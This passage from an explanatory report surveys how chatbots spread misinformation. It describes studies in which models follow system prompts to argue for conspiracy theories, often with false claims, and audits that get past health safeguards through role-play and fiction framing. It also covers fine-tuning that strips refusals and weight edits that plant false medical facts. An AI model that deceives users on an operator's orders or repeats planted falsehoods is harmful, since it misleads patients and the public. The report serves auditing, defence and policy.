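A shorter instruction can help when the false information comes from the user. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six models with and without a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. They counted an answer as a failure if it treated the invented detail as real.

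Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the warning lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, went from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the senior researchers as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", which exaggerates the average reduction of a third. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, made no real difference.

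A Mount Sinai-led team later tested reminders to verify doubtful requests or refer them to someone else. The team used 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 clinical cases that included unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% and that 19 of the 20 models improved.

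In each set of tests, the model received the same case ten times, and its choice stayed in the same category in 80.4% of the sets. In some of the other sets, it switched between safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tried a dangerous instruction once and got a safe answer could therefore still get a harmful one later.

These reminders worked better than the warning in the search experiment, perhaps because the models had learned enough about medicine in training to help them recognize an invented disease. Dong and colleagues used false claims about the period after the models' training ended, so the models had little to check them against. A general warning gives a model no information about which of two recent reports is wrong.

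The reminders also don't give models a general ability to recognise falsehoods. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study with more than a million prompts, which found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social media posts. The study concluded that current safeguards don't reliably separate fact from fabrication.

### Models that refuse

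Developers can also train a model not to mislead people, regardless of its instructions. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four recent models. The system prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, and each model had its developer's default safety settings. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

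| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in only 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the conspiracy theory, which is why belief fell instead of staying the same. An operator who tried to spread a conspiracy theory with this model would, on average, have reduced belief in it.

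Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok did, even though its share of false claims was about half theirs. A safeguard that only reduced false statements might therefore do little to make a compliant model less persuasive.

OpenAI's later model was far more resistant than GPT-4o, which had argued for the theory in 97% of conversations in Study 2. The experiment doesn't show what OpenAI changed. The Gemini figure covers two versions because Google replaced the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study.

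Modi and colleagues' audit, published in JMIR Infodemiology in April 2026, gives a very different ranking. Between 27 and 30 November 2025, they sent each of six public chatbots 90 requests for health disinformation, covering six false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. A third of the requests were direct, a third gave the chatbot a character to play, and a third were framed as fiction. An answer failed if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

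| Chatbot | Direct | Character | Fiction | All 90 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

Testing a chatbot with only one style of question can miss failures. Gemini would have received a perfect score in an audit that used only direct requests. Its safeguards apparently responded more to the wording of a request than to its content.

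Microsoft's Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, while ChatGPT ran on the slightly newer GPT-5.1. Copilot failed two-thirds of the time and ChatGPT never did. The newer model may have been safer, but the companies also add their own instructions and filters, which could account for much of the difference.

ChatGPT's and Claude's perfect scores don't prove they never fail. Even if all 90 answers were independent, a true failure rate of about 3% could have produced no failures. The six claims are also among the best-known medical falsehoods, so developers have had years to prepare for them. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that all seven models it tested were substantially vulnerable to requests for disinformation.

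Developers have since released new models, whose safeguards could be better or worse. ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes complied with direct requests in 2023 but never did in 2025. Over the same period, Copilot went from refusing every direct request to complying with almost half. In a more recent test, by the Brennan Center in 2026, chatbots disputed every election conspiracy theory. But the researchers posed as users, so the test doesn't show how the chatbots would respond to a hostile operator.

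### Why Claude resisted one test and complied in the other

Claude refused all 90 requests in the health audit but argued for a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations in Study 4. Both results can be right because the tests differed in almost every way.

| | Health audit | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access | Anthropic's own website | OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models |
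| Who gave the instruction | A user | The operator, through the system prompt |
| Task | Produce one of six well-known health falsehoods | Argue for a theory that the participant was unsure about |
| What counted as compliance | Presenting the false claim as fact | Trying to persuade, whether or not the claims were true |

Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own website and can add filters there. The researchers wrote the system prompt themselves when they used OpenRouter, so their instructions carried an operator's authority. A request to argue for a Kennedy assassination theory also looks more like a debating exercise than a request for a false cancer cure does.

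An earlier result suggests that compliance depends on both how a model is accessed and what topic the request covers. In the 2025 experiment on five models, researchers used system prompts to demand false health answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 8 of 20 cases. That rate is well above its successor's on the public website and well below the rate in Study 4. But these were three different models, and nobody changed one condition at a time, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

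Whether a model resists manipulation depends on more than whether the instructions come from a user or the operator. In the two newer tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused users' requests, and its GPT-5.2 mostly refused to follow the operator's instructions. For the county health department, a good score for a company's public chatbot is weak evidence of how a contractor's chatbot built on the same company's models will behave.

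### Who can remove a safeguard

Costello and colleagues added their truth constraint by editing the system prompt, and an operator can remove one the same way. A constraint in the county's prompt could make its chatbot more careful day to day, but an intruder with the password could delete it and add an instruction to lie. Source lists, page filters and answer checks have the same weakness if the operator runs them. They protect users from outsiders and honest mistakes only while the operator keeps them in place.

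Refusals that a model learned in training are harder to remove because they are part of its billions of numbers, which someone who rents the model can't edit directly. They can still reword the instructions until the model complies, or switch to another model. With a service such as OpenRouter, switching can be as easy as changing a name in the software. If GPT-5.2 refused an operator's instructions in early 2026, the operator could have switched to any of the other three models in Study 4, so one developer's careful training protects that developer's users more than the public.

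Some developers let customers train a rented model further, which can also remove its refusals. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, removed refusals this way from the GPT-4o used in Study 1. The developer can at least watch for such training, block it and close the customer's account.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can train away its refusals on their own computers, and the developer can't recall the copies. They also don't need one of the most advanced models, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop.

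Someone could also tamper with an open-weight model and pass it on to well-meaning operators. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed in 2024 that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false medical facts without hurting its performance on other medical tasks. The researchers tested the method with 1,025 false facts. Test scores might not reveal the tampering, but a hospital could compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the original developer published. A match would show that the copy had not been altered, but not that the original was free of planted claims.

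Control over the model also helps honest operators. Copilot's safeguards against direct requests got worse between 2023 and 2025 as Microsoft updated the service, and users had no control over the updates. A health department that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can test it, add the kind of reminder that helped 19 of the 20 models in the clinical study, and keep using that version until it has tested the next one.

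## What can users, outside auditors and the law do?

In experiments published in 2026, chatbots had about half as much influence on people who were warned that the chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made almost no difference, yet the EU's main rule on chatbots requires little more than that. Users can also check answers, and outside auditors can test chatbots, but both will miss false answers that nobody thinks to question.

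### A button for checking answers

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational tone makes people trust false health information, and whether a chance to verify the answer protects them. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Half the versions of the chatbot were highly conversational and half were not. The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

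- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they had to click before they could continue, which checked whether evidence backed the answer
- the same kind of button, which they could click or ignore.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar argue that this happens because people usually assume machines are mechanical and lack human judgment, but are less likely to think of this when the chatbot is chatty. Anyone who controls a chatbot's system prompt can set its style in one line.

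A warning icon did not help, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claim. Nearly half of those offered the button clicked it.

But the people who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with. Suppose half the users would rate the chatbot's credibility at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. If only the first half clicked, the clickers would average 40, compared with 50 in a group that had no button, even if the button did nothing. Comparing everyone who had a button with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because chance decided who got one. McVerry reports that users who could verify the information were more sceptical. If that group includes people who ignored the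 button, checking probably had some effect of its own.

Another experiment suggests that people who check answers do differ from those who don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened, and it showed that 82 of them consulted ordinary websites for all six questions while 63 did so for none. People with less trust in chatbots were more likely to check, but whether the answer was actually wrong made no clear difference. (The researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have lost trust because they had caught the chatbot in an error.)

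Checking doesn't always help, either. In the same experiment, visiting more websites did not clearly make people more accurate, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which search results are confusing. A parent who searches the web for the broken fridge at the Harlow Road clinic may likewise be led to the planted blog post. Ringing the clinic would be a better check. A verification button that relied on the same web pages as the chatbot would be no safer than the search, and a hostile operator could remove it.

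### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-made doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved as much as those of people who saw no label. They also rated the message about as accurate as people who saw no label did, and were as willing to share it. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would make people more suspicious of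 false ones.

AI labels sometimes change people's opinion of a source without changing whether they use its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. These lower ratings don't prove that labels reduce influence, since people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it.

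*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. Others saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The label did not change how persuasive the chatbot was or how people felt about it, which is unsurprising because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

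Revealing the instructions cut persuasion by about half. It also made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. However, the researchers chose policies on which people were fairly easy to persuade, and the disclosure might become less effective once people had seen it many times.

Warning people can also work without telling them what a particular chatbot has been prompted to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph explaining that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Resistance was not significantly higher among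 people who also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

| What people learned | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | No clear change |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without the label |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 |
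| Chatbots can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Down by about half |

The general warning is the most useful of these against a hostile operator, who would never reveal its real instructions. A teacher or a library could give it without the operator's help. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which fell by less than one point out of 100. However, the warnings reduced the average shift in opinion by only about 2 points, because the chatbots moved many opinions only slightly. Some participants may also have reported less change because the warning made them embarrassed to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them.

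Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes, on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. These experiments did not test, for example, whether a warning helps people resist a claim that a vaccine is dangerous. A warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth, including one correcting a conspiracy theory.

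### What an outside audit can miss

Outside audits like NewsGuard's can show whether a public chatbot repeats a known false claim or cites a propaganda site, and how companies compare. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested each claim twice, once with questions from a fact-checker who wanted to verify it and once with questions from a believer who wanted it confirmed. This method can catch a chatbot that corrects only the fact-checker.

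Audits rarely cover custom chatbots, because there is no complete list of the ones that schools, clinics and companies run, and many require a login. Auditors also can't see private conversations. They usually start with a new account, so their chatbot has no planted memory or earlier messages. If a parent's chatbot has saved a note to trust a supplement seller, an auditor who types the same question as the parent may get a different answer. An audit in English is also weak evidence about answers in Mandarin or Russian, because earlier audits found gaps between languages.

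Infrequent audits can also miss short-lived faults. The faulty instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were active for 16 hours. An auditor who tested Grok at one random time each month would have had about a 2% chance of catching them (16 of roughly 720 hours). Testing at a random time each day would have raised the chance to about 67%. Grok's posts were public and users noticed them at once, but outsiders would not have seen the same fault in private chats.

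Auditors also have to know what to ask about. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days, including about a hundred "reports". A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian described the site as an attempt to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. An audit based on a list of known false claims could not have checked chatbots for the site's claims until somebody noticed the site, and might still have missed any that were accurate but one-sided.

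### How a health department could check its own chatbot

Unlike an outside auditor, the county health department can read its chatbot's instructions and documents. Suppose its staff choose 20 questions that parents often ask, and a nurse writes down the correct answer to each. Once a week, they ask every question three times on the public website, starting a new conversation each time. That produces 60 answers, which one person could read in about an hour.

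Some questions should assume a rumour is true, and some should be in the other languages parents use. Staff should test at irregular times and add a few new questions each week, because a saboteur who knew the list could make the chatbot answer those questions correctly. Staff should also save each answer and the pages it cited.

The number of answers they need depends on how rare the errors are. If a share r of the answers are false and errors occur independently, the chance that n answers include at least one false one is

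P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of answers that are false | Answers needed for an 80% chance of seeing one | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |

For rare errors, dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good estimate of the last column. The 60 weekly answers are therefore enough to catch a 5% error rate spread across all the questions. They are much less reliable for catching an intermittent error on one question. If the chatbot wrongly told parents to postpone the measles vaccine one time in five, three tries would reveal it only 49% of the time. Staff should ask the few questions on which an error could seriously harm a child at least 14 times each. If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time, one try is enough to reveal it.

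If the chatbot normally gets 2% of answers wrong, ordinary errors will turn up in about 70% of weekly checks. Staff should correct each one, but they could wait until they find four or more in a week before looking for a saboteur. At the normal error rate, that would happen by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rose to 10%, it would happen in about 86% of weeks. These figures assume that errors are independent, but three wrong answers to the same question probably have the same cause, so staff should also look at what the errors are about.

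The department also needs a log of every change to the system prompt, the stored documents, the list of websites the chatbot may search and the model version. Each entry should record the time, the person responsible, and the text before and after. Software should copy this information from the live system, since a copy kept by hand can leave things out, as xAI's published prompts did. The people who can edit the prompt should not be able to edit the log.

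Suppose the weekly check finds six errors, up from one, all about vaccines, and the log shows that someone used a contractor's account to change the prompt on Tuesday night. The department can restore the old prompt, rerun the failed questions, and work out which days' conversations were affected. If the log shows no change, a planted web page or an unannounced update by the model's developer is more likely, and the saved citations may help identify which it was. The check won't catch a planted memory in one parent's account, or a lie on a subject none of the questions cover.

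### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission (2026) said that transparency would reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, which William Fry, an Irish law firm, describes as narrow. Organisations that use AI must also disclose AI-generated content on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million, according to Feleppa's *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duty to tell people they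 are talking to an AI.

None of these disclosure duties makes a false answer illegal. A chatbot can say it is an AI, then falsely tell a parent that the clinic's vaccines have spoiled, and still comply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators should also require chatbots to disclose any intent to persuade. EU rules already require political adverts to name their sponsors, but those rules don't cover chatbots. A dishonest operator could lie about its intent, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

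Article 5 of the AI Act can also cover false answers. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might well apply if someone sabotaged a European health agency's chatbot to scare parents away from vaccines. It would be harder to apply to a false claim about a candidate, because a regulator would have to show significant harm. Unintentional errors, like those of New York's MyCity chatbot, would probably fall outside the ban. It also may not cover someone who only publishes a false web page that a chatbot repeats, since that person neither supplies nor runs the chatbot.

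In the United States, some of the relevant law is at state level. Since 2019, California has banned bots from hiding that they are bots in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer asks. Neither law requires the chatbot's answers to be true. States can act more easily against a chatbot that pretends to be a doctor. A California law that took effect in 2026 bans AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* describes a case in Pennsylvania, where state investigators accused a chatbot persona called "Emilie" of claiming to hold a medical licence and giving a made-up licence number. Such rules cover false credentials, but a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a doctor could still give the same bad advice.

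| Rule | Must the chatbot disclose that it is an AI? | Does the rule cover a false answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | No | Only if it involves purposeful deception and significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Not individually, but the largest services must reduce wider risks |
| California's bot law | Yes, in sales and election messages | No |
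| California's health licence law | No | Only a false suggestion that the AI is licensed |

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, focuses more on risks to society than on individual chatbot answers. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, public security and people's well-being.

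Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, although many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. A small health agency's chatbot is far below the threshold for these duties, even if it runs on an OpenAI model.

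The Act could still help auditors study private conversations. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data to study risks to society. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Data from similar requests to OpenAI might show how often people ask about a planted story and how often they get a false answer. Researchers without approval will have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which probably includes few private conversations.
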